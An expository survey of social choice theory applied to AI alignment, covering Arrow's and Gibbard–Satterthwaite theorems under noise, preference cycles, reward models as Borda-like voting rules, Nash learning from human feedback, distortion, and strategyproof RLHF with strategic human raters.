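Majority voting on each pair meets all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity, so it would be good enough in practice if Condorcet cycles were rare. In Xia's model of their smoothed probability, an adversary chooses each voter's probability distribution over rankings from a fixed menu, and every distribution on the menu gives every ranking some chance. Xia proved that if the adversary can't make the voters' average distribution contain a majority cycle (counting a tie as a link in either direction), the chance of a cycle shrinks exponentially as the electorate grows. Otherwise, the adversary can keep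 that chance above a fixed level in arbitrarily large electorates.

Suppose all raters are trying to report the same ranking, some more carelessly than others but all clearly better than chance. The average vote on every pair then favours the shared ranking, and cycles become rare. But if the menu treats all the options alike, the adversary can spread the voters evenly so that every pair is tied on average, and cycles persist. So noise removes cycles caused by mistakes about a shared ranking, but not those caused by real disagreement.

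Replacing majority voting with a cleverer rule doesn't help much. The standard test is an electorate in which everyone votes at random. Koehler and Mossel (2020), in *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, recount that Guilbaud calculated in 1952 that majority voting in a large electorate of this kind produces a cycle among three options about 8.8% of the time. In 2002 Gil Kalai proved that a rule satisfying IIA with a very low chance of a cycle must be close to a dictatorship, provided that each option beats each other option exactly half the time. Mossel removed that condition and allowed more than three options.

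By Mossel's theorem, a rule for three options that satisfies IIA can make cycles rare under random votes only if it nearly always copies one voter's ranking, nearly always reverses it, or nearly always puts the same option at the top or bottom. If it differs from every rule that always does one of these things in at least a fraction ε of elections, its chance of a cycle is at least some δ that depends on ε but not on the number of voters. Mossel's original value for δ was $e^{-C/\varepsilon^{21}}$, with C a constant, which is $e^{-10^{21}C}$ at ε = 0.1. Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, raised it to a constant times ε³ and showed that this is nearly the best possible. One rule that comes close to this bound always puts a above b and normally puts c between them, but reverses either of c's two comparisons if enough voters object, with the threshold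 set so that each reversal has probability ε. A cycle needs both reversals at once, and because they tend not to occur together, its probability is roughly ε³, rather than the ε² it would be if they were independent.

Nobody votes completely at random, but the theorem also covers small noise. If the starting ballots are completely random, adding noise that treats the options alike leaves them completely random, so a cycle still has probability at least δ. This probability is an average over starting profiles, so for any amount of noise, an adversary can choose a profile that gives a cycle with probability at least δ. Arrow's theorem therefore survives smoothing for rules that satisfy IIA exactly.

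It can fail to survive when voters influence one another. Koehler and Mossel studied a model in which each voter tends to agree with everyone else, with strength β. With three options and a large electorate, the chance that majority voting produces a cycle is

$$1-\frac{3}{2\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{3}{4\beta-9}\right)\qquad\text{for } \beta<\tfrac34.$$

The chance of a cycle is 8.8% when β is 0, 3.9% when β is 0.5, and close to zero as β approaches 0.75. Above 0.75, cycles are exponentially rare. Below it, every rule satisfying IIA has some fixed chance of a cycle unless it is close to one of Mossel's exceptions. If voters influence each other only in pairs, cycles persist no matter how strong the influence is.

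Similar results exist for logically connected yes-or-no questions. Suppose one rater judges an answer both false and harmful, another judges it only false, and a third judges it only harmful. Most raters then consider it false and most consider it harmful, but most deny that it is both. *Classification aggregation* (2026) cites Filmus and colleagues, who proved an approximate version of this "doctrinal paradox" in which the permitted error doesn't depend on the number of voters.

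### Two loopholes in the smoothed theorem

Flanigan and colleagues relax all of Arrow's demands at once, including IIA, requiring each to hold only with a probability that approaches 1 as the electorate grows. They use a version of the theorem for rules that pick a single winner, where unanimity means that an option everyone ranks first must win. The near-dictatorship described earlier, which follows voter 1's preferences on every profile but one, meets these relaxed demands, but only because Arrow's definition of a dictator allows no exceptions.

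Flanigan and colleagues therefore propose a stronger requirement, local non-dictatorship. On any profile, each voter must be able to submit some ranking whose first choice would lose if the other ballots stayed the same. The near-dictatorship fails this on almost every profile. Flanigan and colleagues left open whether noise makes the stronger requirement compatible with the other two, and no published answer seems to have appeared by December 2026.

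The literal answer to the question is yes, but it is easy and unhelpful. A rule that elects option a whatever the ballots meets IIA and local non-dictatorship on every profile. It violates unanimity only when every voter ranks the same other option first, and noise almost always prevents that. If 1,000 voters all rank b first among three options, and each has a 10% chance of casting a random ballot, the chance that all of them still rank b first is about 10⁻³⁰. Electing voter 1's *last* choice also works. Under noise, unanimity is therefore as easy to evade as non-dictatorship was. It would be more useful to ask about rules that also respect near-unanimous preferences, excluding the degenerate rules on Mossel's list.

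### Which failures persist in common voting rules

Flanigan and colleagues checked how several ordinary voting rules behave under noise, because Arrow's theorem doesn't show this. Plurality elects the option ranked first on the most ballots. Borda gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. Minimax elects the option whose worst defeat in a majority contest is smallest. Kemeny–Young finds the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots and elects its top option. Copeland gives an option one point for each majority contest it wins and half a point for each tie.

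They tested these rules against IIA, in the single-winner form where a can't lose to b unless someone changes their mind about a and b, and against the following conditions:

- **Condorcet:** an option that beats every other in majority contests must win.
- **Majority:** an option that more than half the voters rank first must win.
- **Consistency:** if separate groups of voters each elect the same option, they must also elect it together.

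In the table, "fails" means that, for some starting profile, the rule still violates the condition with probability approaching 1 after small noise is added. "Rescued" means that the rule violates the condition in the worst case but almost never after noise is added.

| Rule | Condorcet | Majority | Consistency | IIA | Single winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Fails | Always met | Always met | Fails | Rescued |
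| Borda, veto and similar scoring rules | Fails | Fails | Always met | Fails | Rescued |
| Minimax | Always met | Always met | Fails | Fails | Rescued |
| Kemeny–Young | Always met | Always met | Fails | Fails | Rescued |
| Copeland | Always met | Always met | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In the first four columns, every rule that fails in the worst case also fails under noise. Borda shows why when 600 voters rank the options a, b, c and 400 rank them b, c, a. Then b wins with 1,400 points to a's 1,200, although 60% of voters rank a first. If 10% of voters cast random ballots, b's expected lead is still about nine standard deviations, and a's expected majority about ten. Borda also violates IIA on this profile. If the 400 voters moved c to last place, a would win by 1,600 to 1,400, although no voter had changed their ranking of a relative to b.

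Ties under Copeland's rule survive noise because the scores do not depend on the size of each majority. In a Condorcet cycle with three options and equal blocks of voters, each option wins one pairwise contest, and small changes in the margins leave each with one point.

Conditions about small groups also usually hold under noise. Under every rule in the table, a group much smaller than √n can almost never change the winner, so it rarely gains by misreporting or not voting.

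A failure that persists under noise may still be small. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) scores voting rules by how nearly they satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and unanimity, and the Borda count scores well on data from Scottish elections. Arrow's theorem implies that only a dictatorship can have a perfect IIA score on every profile without violating unanimity, but it doesn't limit how close to perfect another rule can come.

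### Breaking ties fairly

The conflict between anonymity, neutrality and always naming one winner is far more fragile. With two options, it arises only in exact ties. With more options, it arises if every option can be moved by some renaming that leaves the ballot counts unchanged. The cycle in equal blocks is an example, because renaming a to b, b to c and c to a gives back the same ballots. Whichever option wins, neutrality and anonymity then require a different one to win. Changing a single ballot breaks this symmetry, although the majority cycle survives noise.

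Xia proved that the best possible rule fails with exponentially small probability unless the adversary can make the average voter symmetric in the way just described, in which case the probability shrinks as a power of n. With three options, the symmetry splits the six rankings into two sets of three, and the counts within each set must be equal. This gives four equations, so the probability of failure is of order n⁻².

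Ordinary tie-breaking does much worse. Breaking ties alphabetically violates neutrality, and following a particular voter's ranking violates anonymity. So under Borda and similar rules, both methods fail about as often as ties occur, with probability of order n^(−1/2) in the worst case.

Xia's alternative, the most popular singleton ranking, uses the ballots to break ties. It considers only rankings whose number of ballots no other ranking shares, and picks the most common of these to break the tie. If the six rankings have 300, 300, 200, 100, 60 and 40 ballots, the ranking with 200 decides. The method treats all voters and options alike, and fails only if every ranking shares its count with another. With m options there are m! rankings, so failure requires at least m!/2 independent equations between the counts to hold, and its probability is at most of order n^(−m!/4).

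The bound on the failure rate of Xia's method shrinks as n⁻¹·⁵ for three options and n⁻⁶ for four. If the electorate becomes 100 times larger, the alphabetical method's failure rate falls by a factor of 10, while the bound for Xia's method falls by a factor of 1,000 with three options and a trillion with four. When the number of options is even, no method's failure rate can fall faster than this bound.

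These rates assume that every ranking has a reasonable chance of appearing. The choice of voting rule matters more under Mallows noise, where small swaps are much more likely than reversals. Suppose there are six options and the noise parameter φ falls from 1/5 to 1/10, so the share of ballots that noise changes falls from about 66% to 40%. By Flanigan and colleagues' bounds, doubling the number of voters is enough to keep ties about as rare under plurality and Borda. Minimax needs at least 8 times as many voters, and veto needs at least 2⁴ = 16 times as many (a footnote in their paper misprints this as 32).

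This happens because the rules differ in how far an option must move to break a tie. Under plurality, a voter who swaps their top two options changes the score. The veto tie described earlier lasts until one of the top two options falls to last place on some ballot. With six options and n voters, it survives with probability at least 1 − nφ⁴. This probability can fall below one half only with more than 312 voters when φ is 1/5, and more than 5,000 when φ is 1/10.

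### Reward models as voting rules

A reward model trained on many people's comparisons is also a voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that standard training ranks answers by their Borda scores, given unlimited data and a separate reward for each answer. Let Borda(y) be the probability that a random rater prefers answer y to a randomly drawn answer z. The rewards r that best fit the Bradley–Terry model satisfy

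$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\!\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}\right].$$

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a higher Borda score always goes with a higher reward.

The Borda row of the table therefore applies to reward models. If 60% of raters rank three answers a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a, the fitted reward for b is about 0.3 higher than for a. The model predicts that 58% of raters prefer b to a, but 60% prefer a. Small random errors by the raters don't change this result.

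The ranking of a and b depends on how often c appears in the comparisons. If c appears less than half as often as a or b, a gets the highest reward. A language model that produces many paraphrases of c can therefore change the ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, though someone has to decide what counts as similar.

This dependence on c violates IIA, which is how standard training avoids the contradiction in Arrow's theorem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls results like Arrow's "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for AI training, because a model's possible answers form a vast, structured space and the model changes as developers collect data. Many developers replace the raters' votes on each pair with a single majority label before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this turns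 Borda into Copeland, which would rank a first in the example but would leave a three-way cycle tied.

Real reward models have a further problem because they calculate every answer's reward from shared parameters. In 2024 Ge and colleagues proved that this can lead a model to rank two answers in the opposite order from every rater. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example with two features, which could be detail and accuracy. Suppose a rater values a unit of detail at 0.5 and a unit of accuracy at 1. Answer x has one unit of detail, y has neither feature, and z has 0.01 less detail and 0.01 more accuracy than y. The rater prefers z to y. But if the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1, the comparisons with x dominate the fit, so the model puts nearly all the weight on detail and ranks y above z. Disagreements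 among several raters can limit the weights in much the same way.

Noise in the labels doesn't fix this. The model would rank z above y only if it gave accuracy more weight than detail, and a few mislabelled comparisons wouldn't shift the weights nearly that far. Noise makes exact unanimity rare among many raters, but overruling 95% of them is almost as bad as overruling them all. The harm may be small because y and z have nearly identical features in the model, but two texts with similar features can still differ in one crucial word.

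More flexible reward models don't remove the problem either. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks, by constructing a bad case for each type of model. Choosing the comparisons differently is more promising. For linear reward models, they showed that unanimity holds under suitable assumptions if the differences between the compared answers are all the same size and are spread evenly across all directions, although a majority's preferences can still lose.

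Hollender and Kraiczy also apply these results to training in which the "voters" are written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Unanimity matters more there because a handful of principles can easily agree. But with so few voters, results about large electorates offer little protection.

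## Preference cycles among many possible answers

The voting theorems in the last section let the number of voters grow while the number of options stays small. But language model training usually involves a few raters and an enormous number of possible answers. In that setting, randomness in people's rankings can create preference cycles instead of removing them.

### When one score per answer is enough

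RLHF relies on a reward model fitted to raters' choices between pairs of answers, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model gives each answer a single score, so if a scores higher than b, and b higher than c, then a scores higher than c. No reward model can therefore agree with every majority in a Condorcet cycle.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that if there are no ties, only cycles can prevent a reward function from agreeing with every majority. When there are no cycles, one can build such a function by starting at any answer and repeatedly moving to one that beats the current answer. This walk can't return to an earlier answer, so it ends at one that beats all the others, called a Condorcet winner. That answer gets the highest reward and is removed, and the process repeats with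 the remaining answers.

Checking for cycles of three is enough, because every longer cycle contains one. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a cycle. Otherwise a beats c, and a, c and d form a cycle.

This condition only requires the rewards to match the direction of each majority. The Bradley–Terry formula must also match the exact percentages. If 73% of raters prefer a to b and 73% prefer b to c, the formula fixes the share who prefer a to c at 88%. Almost any small disturbance to these percentages breaks the match, though usually not by much.

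Training can also fail to find a suitable reward function when one exists. In the last section's example, b got the highest reward although 60% of raters ranked a first.

### Three raters and hundreds of answers

Liu and colleagues then asked how often cycles occur when rankings are random. In their Luce model, every answer has a positive weight. A rater picks a top answer with probability proportional to the weights, picks the next from those that remain in the same way, and so on. With equal weights, all rankings are equally likely. If at least three raters rank n answers independently and all the weights lie in a fixed range, the chance of a cycle is at least

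$$1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂.

The probability of avoiding cycles falls exponentially as the number of answers grows, which can be shown by dividing the answers into separate groups of three. Under the Luce model, the rankings within different groups are independent. With three raters and equal weights, each group forms a cycle with probability 1/18, so the probability that none of 100 groups forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. Among 300 answers, the probability of a cycle is therefore at least about 99.7%. Unequal weights make cycles rarer, but as long as the weights stay in the fixed range, each group's probability of a cycle stays above some minimum. Even choosing weights from that range to avoid cycles would almost certainly fail with enough answers.

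A cycle somewhere in the list might not matter if one answer still beat all the others. Liu and colleagues proved that this becomes unlikely too. Up to logarithmic factors, the chance that m raters produce a Condorcet winner is of order

$$n^{\,1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil},$$

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. For three raters the exponent is 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, and for five it is 1 − 5/3 = −2/3. Ignoring the logarithms, 100 times as many answers make a winner 10 times rarer with three raters and about 22 times rarer with five.

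The exponent for three raters can be explained by a short calculation. An answer wins only if no rival ranks above it on two of the three lists. If two raters each place k rivals above it at random, about k²/n of those rivals will be the same, so k can't be much larger than √n for the answer to win. The chance that an answer is among the top √n on all three lists is (1/√n)³, so the chance that any of the n answers wins is about n · (1/√n)³ = n^(−1/2).

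An answer that is much better than each of its rivals can still fail to beat them all if there are enough of them. Suppose one answer has a weight of 100 and its rivals each have a weight of 1, so a rater prefers it to any particular rival 99% of the time. With three raters, it beats every rival about 97% of the time when there are 100 rivals, about 29% when there are 10,000, and about 0.2% when there are a million.

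The explicit upper bound in the proof is much weaker than the rate suggests. Even with three raters and equal weights, the bound doesn't fall below 1 until there are about 10³⁰ answers. Liu and colleagues' simulations match the predicted rate with far fewer answers.

### Why more voters help and more answers don't

Suppose each rater prefers the better of two answers 60% of the time. A majority of three raters picks the worse one 35% of the time, while a majority of 1,001 almost never does. If the number of raters stays small, adding answers creates more close pairs for the majority to get wrong.

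The theorem is compatible with Xia's finding that cycles become exponentially rare when many voters share a ranking. With unequal weights, Liu and colleagues' constants depend on the number of raters, so cycles among a fixed list of answers can disappear as more raters join. With equal weights, there is no shared ranking, and cycles remain regardless of the number of raters.

This also limits what the theorem implies about reward models. For any two answers, the Luce model is the Bradley–Terry model with the logarithm of each weight as the reward, so a reward function exists that perfectly fits the population the raters come from. If the three raters are a committee and only their own wishes count, their cycles are real disagreements that no reward model can represent. But if they are a sample of millions of users, the cycles are sampling error, and a reward model that smooths them out is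 closer to the users' preferences than the raters' majorities are.

### How often real preferences cycle

Real raters also agree more than the theorem assumes. The theorem keeps all weights within a fixed range, which makes every new answer a serious competitor, but most possible strings of text are worthless to everyone. If each answer had a tenth of the weight of the next better one, three raters would produce a Condorcet winner at least 97% of the time, however long the list.

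In elections, a Condorcet winner is more likely when there are many voters per option. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found one in 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish ones and all 328 Australian ones. Each group averaged hundreds or thousands of voters per candidate. Only 74% of 22,309 online polls, which were typically much smaller, had a winner, although exact ties probably explain some of the polls without one. Winners are also more common when voters share similar opinions. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports winners in about 96% of elections in datasets close to consensus, but in only 37% of elections that ranked cities.

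Comparisons between AI models can resemble Liu and colleagues' setting more closely. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output as voters that rank language models. In 51 of 57 test subjects, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle among three models. That figure is high, but a subject counted if a search through many combinations found even one cycle.

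Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studied human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation in the voting odds was cyclic, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone. The excess is statistically significant, but after correction for noise, the best single score loses only about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. For scale, the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. Xing warns that pooling different prompts and voters can itself create cycles.

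A single AI judge can also give cyclic preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of tests with GPT-4o as the judge and 15.3% with Gemini 2.5. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) found them in up to 6.7% of samples and attributes them mainly to random error, which it tries to remove before training. None of these figures measures how often human majorities cycle over answers to one prompt, the theorem's subject.

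### Cycles that cost little

Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats all three. A system that finds the fourth answer loses nothing. More generally, they prove that the answers divide into tiers, where each tier is a single answer or a cycle and every answer beats all those in lower tiers. Only a cycle in the top tier affects the choice of the best answer.

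A cycle of three also needs at least one fairly weak majority. Each rater's ranking can agree with at most two of the three links, so the three majorities add up to at most 200%, and the smallest is at most 67%. Real cycles can be far closer to a tie, and noise can remove such a cycle as easily as it creates one. Todd and Volić report winning margins of 225, 73 and 15 votes around a cycle in a 2021 Minneapolis council election with roughly 10,000 voters. If 10% of the voters had cast random ballots, the smallest margin would have reversed more than a third of the time, leaving one candidate who beat all the others.

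How far a ranking method falls short of the best possible ranking can still depend on how it handles cycles. *Close and Sort* (2026) found cycles in 1,249 of 3,600 profiles of judgements by language models. On those profiles, Borda rankings fell short by an average of 0.099 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.055 for a method designed for cyclic preferences.

### Nash learning from human feedback

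Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single score with a preference model, which estimates the probability that people prefer one answer to another. Two language models compete, each learning to give answers that people prefer to the other's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither model can do better by changing its policy alone, and no other policy's answers are preferred to either model's more than half the time.

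If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium always gives that answer. If preferences form a cycle, it randomises. Suppose 60% of people prefer a to b, 70% prefer b to c, and 55% prefer c to a. Each answer's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the equilibrium gives answer a 57% of the time, b 14% and c 29%. Liu and colleagues proved that the equilibrium uses only answers from the top tier.

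The equilibrium depends on whether majorities cycle, not on how large the minorities are. If the same 51% of people prefer one answer to every other, the system gives that answer every time, and the preferences of the other 49% have no effect. This randomness therefore doesn't always preserve minority preferences, although it is presented as a way to do so.

The preference model will also contain errors. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that the system still finds a Condorcet winner if the model gets the direction of every majority right, even when its percentages are wrong. Keeping to the top tier of a cycle is harder, because the model's probabilities for "a over b" and "b over a" must add up to 1, and several preference models in use don't guarantee this.

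Developers might want the system to give different answers in proportions that reflect the diversity of people's preferences. Shi and colleagues also proved that no smooth way of turning pairwise preferences into the game's payoffs can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches these proportions, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

### How much average welfare training loses

Majority votes don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another, so even a Condorcet winner can be a poor choice. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this problem by distortion, the worst-case ratio, over populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. Each user assigns answers utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses between them according to the Bradley–Terry model, where a higher β means fewer mistakes.

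Suppose 20% of users value answer a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. If β is 5, the minority chooses a over another answer 99% of the time, and the majority does so by mistake 38% of the time. Every answer, including a, then wins about half of its comparisons. The average utility of a is 0.2 and that of each other answer is 0.08, but this difference can't be seen from the win totals. If the minority shrinks to 19%, a narrowly loses every comparison even though its average utility is still more than twice that of any other answer.

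Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. Nash learning achieves this bound. For RLHF without a penalty for departing from the original model, they proved an upper limit equal to the square of the same expression.

| β | Chance of choosing utility 1 over utility 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF |
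|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Guarantees improve as people make more mistakes, because the mistakes reveal how strongly people care. When people never make mistakes, Borda, the voting rule that matches RLHF, has infinite distortion.

The guarantee for RLHF fails when training must keep the system close to the original model. Suppose nearly every comparison involves an answer c that the original model almost never gives, so training can only choose between a and b. Let β be 10. Almost everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while 0.02% of users value b at 1 and the others at 0. Answer b beats c slightly more often than a does, so RLHF favours b, although a's average utility is about 500 times higher. Gölz and colleagues proved that this gap can grow exponentially with β, but the bound for Nash learning still holds. They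 leave open whether RLHF does this badly when the comparisons come from the original model's own answers.

Noise can improve the worst case of one voting method and worsen that of another. In *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024) place voters and candidates in a space and define distortion as the voters' total distance from the winner divided by the lowest total possible for any candidate. In one model, where a candidate's appeal falls with the square of distance, noisy voting lowers the limit on Copeland's distortion in large elections from 5 to 2. But if the winner is the first choice of a randomly chosen voter, noise raises the distortion from 3 to at least 6 with 101 candidates, and the distortion keeps growing as more candidates join. Each distant candidate has only a small chance of being a noisy voter's first choice, but when there are many of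 them, one of them often wins.

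## Keeping raters honest

The last two sections assumed that raters report their true preferences. A rater who knows how a developer combines the answers may do better by misreporting. A method is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that hardly any voting rule is strategyproof, and a recent theorem extends their result to RLHF. Noise makes opportunities to gain by lying rare when there are many voters, but it helps much less with a small team of raters.

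### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The theorem covers any rule that picks one winner from the voters' rankings. If at least three options can win and no voter is a dictator, then for some set of rankings, a voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

Suppose Ann ranks four answers a, b, c, d; Ben ranks them b, a, c, d; and Cat ranks them b, a, d, c. Under the Borda rule, b beats a 8 points to 7. If Ann instead reports a, c, d, b, b loses two points and a wins 7 to 6. Standard reward-model training also ranks answers by their Borda scores, so *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats raters as voters with reasons to misreport.

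*A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) lists the only voting rules that nobody can manipulate. The first kind always picks a particular voter's favourite from a fixed shortlist. The second has only two possible winners, and gaining support never makes an option lose. Majority voting between two options is of the second kind, so honesty is easy to secure when there are only two.

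### One strategic rater among ten

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want to influence the trained system. Each rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, such as accuracy and politeness. Raters choose one answer from each pair according to the Bradley–Terry model, but they can choose as if their weights were different.

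In one example, one rater cares only about accuracy and another only about politeness. Answer a has 0.5 units of each, while answer b has 0.75 units of accuracy and no politeness. The total reward is 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so a method that maximises the total picks a. If the first rater pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like accuracy, the total for a appears to be 0.5, so the method picks b and the first rater's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The lie still raises that rater's reward if any of these numbers changes slightly, so the bad cases fill a region around this example.

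A lie can also harm the other raters far more than it benefits the liar. Suppose nine raters each value answer a 1 more than answer b, and a tenth values b 0.01 more. Answer b is in verse, which none of them cares about. The tenth rater answers every comparison as if verse were worth 10, the most the method allows. The method then estimates a total value of about 10 for b and 9 for a, so it picks b. The liar gains 0.01 and the others lose 1 each. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a more extreme version of this case to prove that one strategic rater can destroy almost all the benefit of an existing method.

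Small noise doesn't prevent this either, because the report of 10 is well above the other nine raters' combined preference of 9. But the trick works only if the largest report the method accepts outweighs everyone else's preferences combined. It would fail if each of the nine valued option a by 2 more than option b, for a total of 18.

### The price of exact honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that every strategyproof method has a worst-case loss in average reward of at least (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of raters and the best achievable average is about 1. With ten raters, the worst-case loss is at least 0.9.

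The proof turns a vote into a training problem. It uses one prompt and makes each voting option an answer with its own feature, so that raters can value the answers independently. Each rater gets a reward of 1 from their favourite answer, 1 − δ from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest, where δ is tiny. Any training method then acts as a voting rule, since it takes in rankings and returns an answer. If raters can't gain by lying about their preferences, neither can voters under this rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it must be a dictatorship or have at most two possible winners.

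Both kinds of rule can produce a low average reward. Under a dictatorship, suppose the dictator ranks x first and y second, while the other nine raters rank y first and x last. The rule picks x, for an average reward of about 0.1, although y would give almost 1. Under a rule that lets only two answers win, suppose all ten raters have the same top two answers and neither answer can win. The average reward is then close to zero.

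Methods that choose at random have a different bad case, in which every rater has a different favourite but all share a second choice. Picking a random rater's favourite gives an average of 0.1, while the shared second choice would give almost 1. The published proof assumes that a strategyproof random method must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules with two possible winners, which is not quite right. Picking a random rater and tossing a coin between that rater's top two answers is also strategyproof, and it averages 0.55 in the same case. But it too falls to 0.1 if the shared choice is everyone's third and still worth almost 1.

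Small changes in the rewards leave all these losses almost unchanged. The fragile part of the theorem is its requirement of exact honesty, which a method fails if one rater can gain a tiny amount on a single profile. One could instead allow small gains, or measure how often a gain is possible when the votes are noisy.

### Medians instead of averages

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each rater's weights separately and then taking the median weight for each feature. If three raters give politeness weights of −1, 2 and 5, the median is 2. If the third rater exaggerates and reports 50, the average jumps from 2 to 17 but the median stays at 2. They allow for estimation error by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

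Taking the median weight for each feature is not enough to make the method strategyproof, so Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the feature levels policies can achieve form a hyperrectangle, a box in any number of dimensions. This means any achievable level of politeness can go with any achievable level of accuracy. The best policy then pushes each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if negative. A majority vote between these two options therefore decides each feature, and two-option votes are the exception that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem allows.

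Real answers often involve trade-offs. In the earlier example, answer a has 0.5 units each of accuracy and politeness, and answer b has 0.75 units of accuracy alone. Ann's weights for accuracy and politeness are 2 and 0.6, Ben's are 1 and 0, and Cat's are 1 and 1. The median weights are 1 and 0.6, which give a score of 0.8 for a and 0.75 for b, so the method picks a. Ann prefers b, which is worth 1.5 to her, compared with 1.3 for a. If she claims not to care about politeness, the median weight for politeness falls to 0 and the method picks b.

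When the box assumption holds, a rater may still gain a little, because estimation error can give a median the wrong sign and a false report can affect this. Let d be the number of features and n the number of comparisons each rater makes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two guarantees are

$$\text{gain from lying}\le \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},\qquad \text{loss of average reward}\le \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+\kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

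The factor κ is large if the rater's comparisons reveal little about some possible policies, and κ* measures the same thing for the best policy only. Collecting four times as many comparisons halves the limit on the gain.

The √(d/k) term comes from a lemma that the median approaches the average as more raters join. This is true if opinions are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 60% of raters give politeness a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 3. The average is 0.6, but with many raters the median is −1 and stays there as more join. The system then minimises politeness, even though maximising it would give a higher average reward.

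Noise in raters' choices can make lying easier. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that as raters make fewer mistakes, ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that votes on each issue separately. Raters who make no mistakes can lie only about which answer they prefer, but when choices are noisy, raters can also exaggerate how strongly they prefer an answer by choosing it more consistently than they honestly would. The gap between RLHF and the strategyproof rule shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive. The bound on this gap is about seven times larger for raters who choose their preferred answer 95% of the time on the question where their preference is weakest than for raters who do so 99.3% of the time.

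### How often a lie can pay

Noise across a large electorate, by contrast, reduces the opportunities to manipulate the vote by lying. A lie can change the winner only if the vote is nearly tied, which means it is close to one of the thin sheets described earlier, and a large electorate with noise is rarely that close. Flanigan and colleagues conclude that many standard voting rules escape the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in the smoothed sense.

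Suppose equal numbers of voters rank a and b first, and one more voter ranks the options c, b, a. The option with the most first-place votes wins, and a wins ties. The extra voter can gain by ranking b first only if a and b tie among the other voters. If each of the others has a 10% chance of casting a random ballot, they tie about 3% of the time with 1,000 voters and 0.1% with a million.

Other theorems seem to contradict this. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, consider elections with n voters and m options, where m is at least four and every ranking is equally likely. If a rule treats the options alike and differs from every dictatorship on at least a fraction ε of profiles, the chance that some voter can gain by lying is at least

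$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{10^4\,n^3m^{30}}.$$

Mossel and Rácz removed the requirement that the voting rule treat options alike, but their bound is much smaller, $\varepsilon^{15}/(10^{39}n^{67}m^{166})$. With 1,000 voters, four options and ε = 0.1, the two bounds are about 10⁻³³ and 10⁻³⁵⁵. They say they did not try to optimise the numbers. They wanted to show that the chance of a random lie succeeding falls no faster than a polynomial. This matters for proposals to protect elections by making successful lies computationally hard to find, because a computer trying random lies could find a successful one in a polynomial number of attempts.

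The two sets of results are compatible because a probability of 1/√n tends to zero but is still far larger than 1/n³. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) points out that under plurality, the share of profiles that a single voter can manipulate is at most a constant times 1/√n. The lower bounds for random votes, like Mossel's for cycles, also apply to smoothed votes. So for standard rules, the worst smoothed chance that a voter can gain by lying shrinks only polynomially as the electorate grows.

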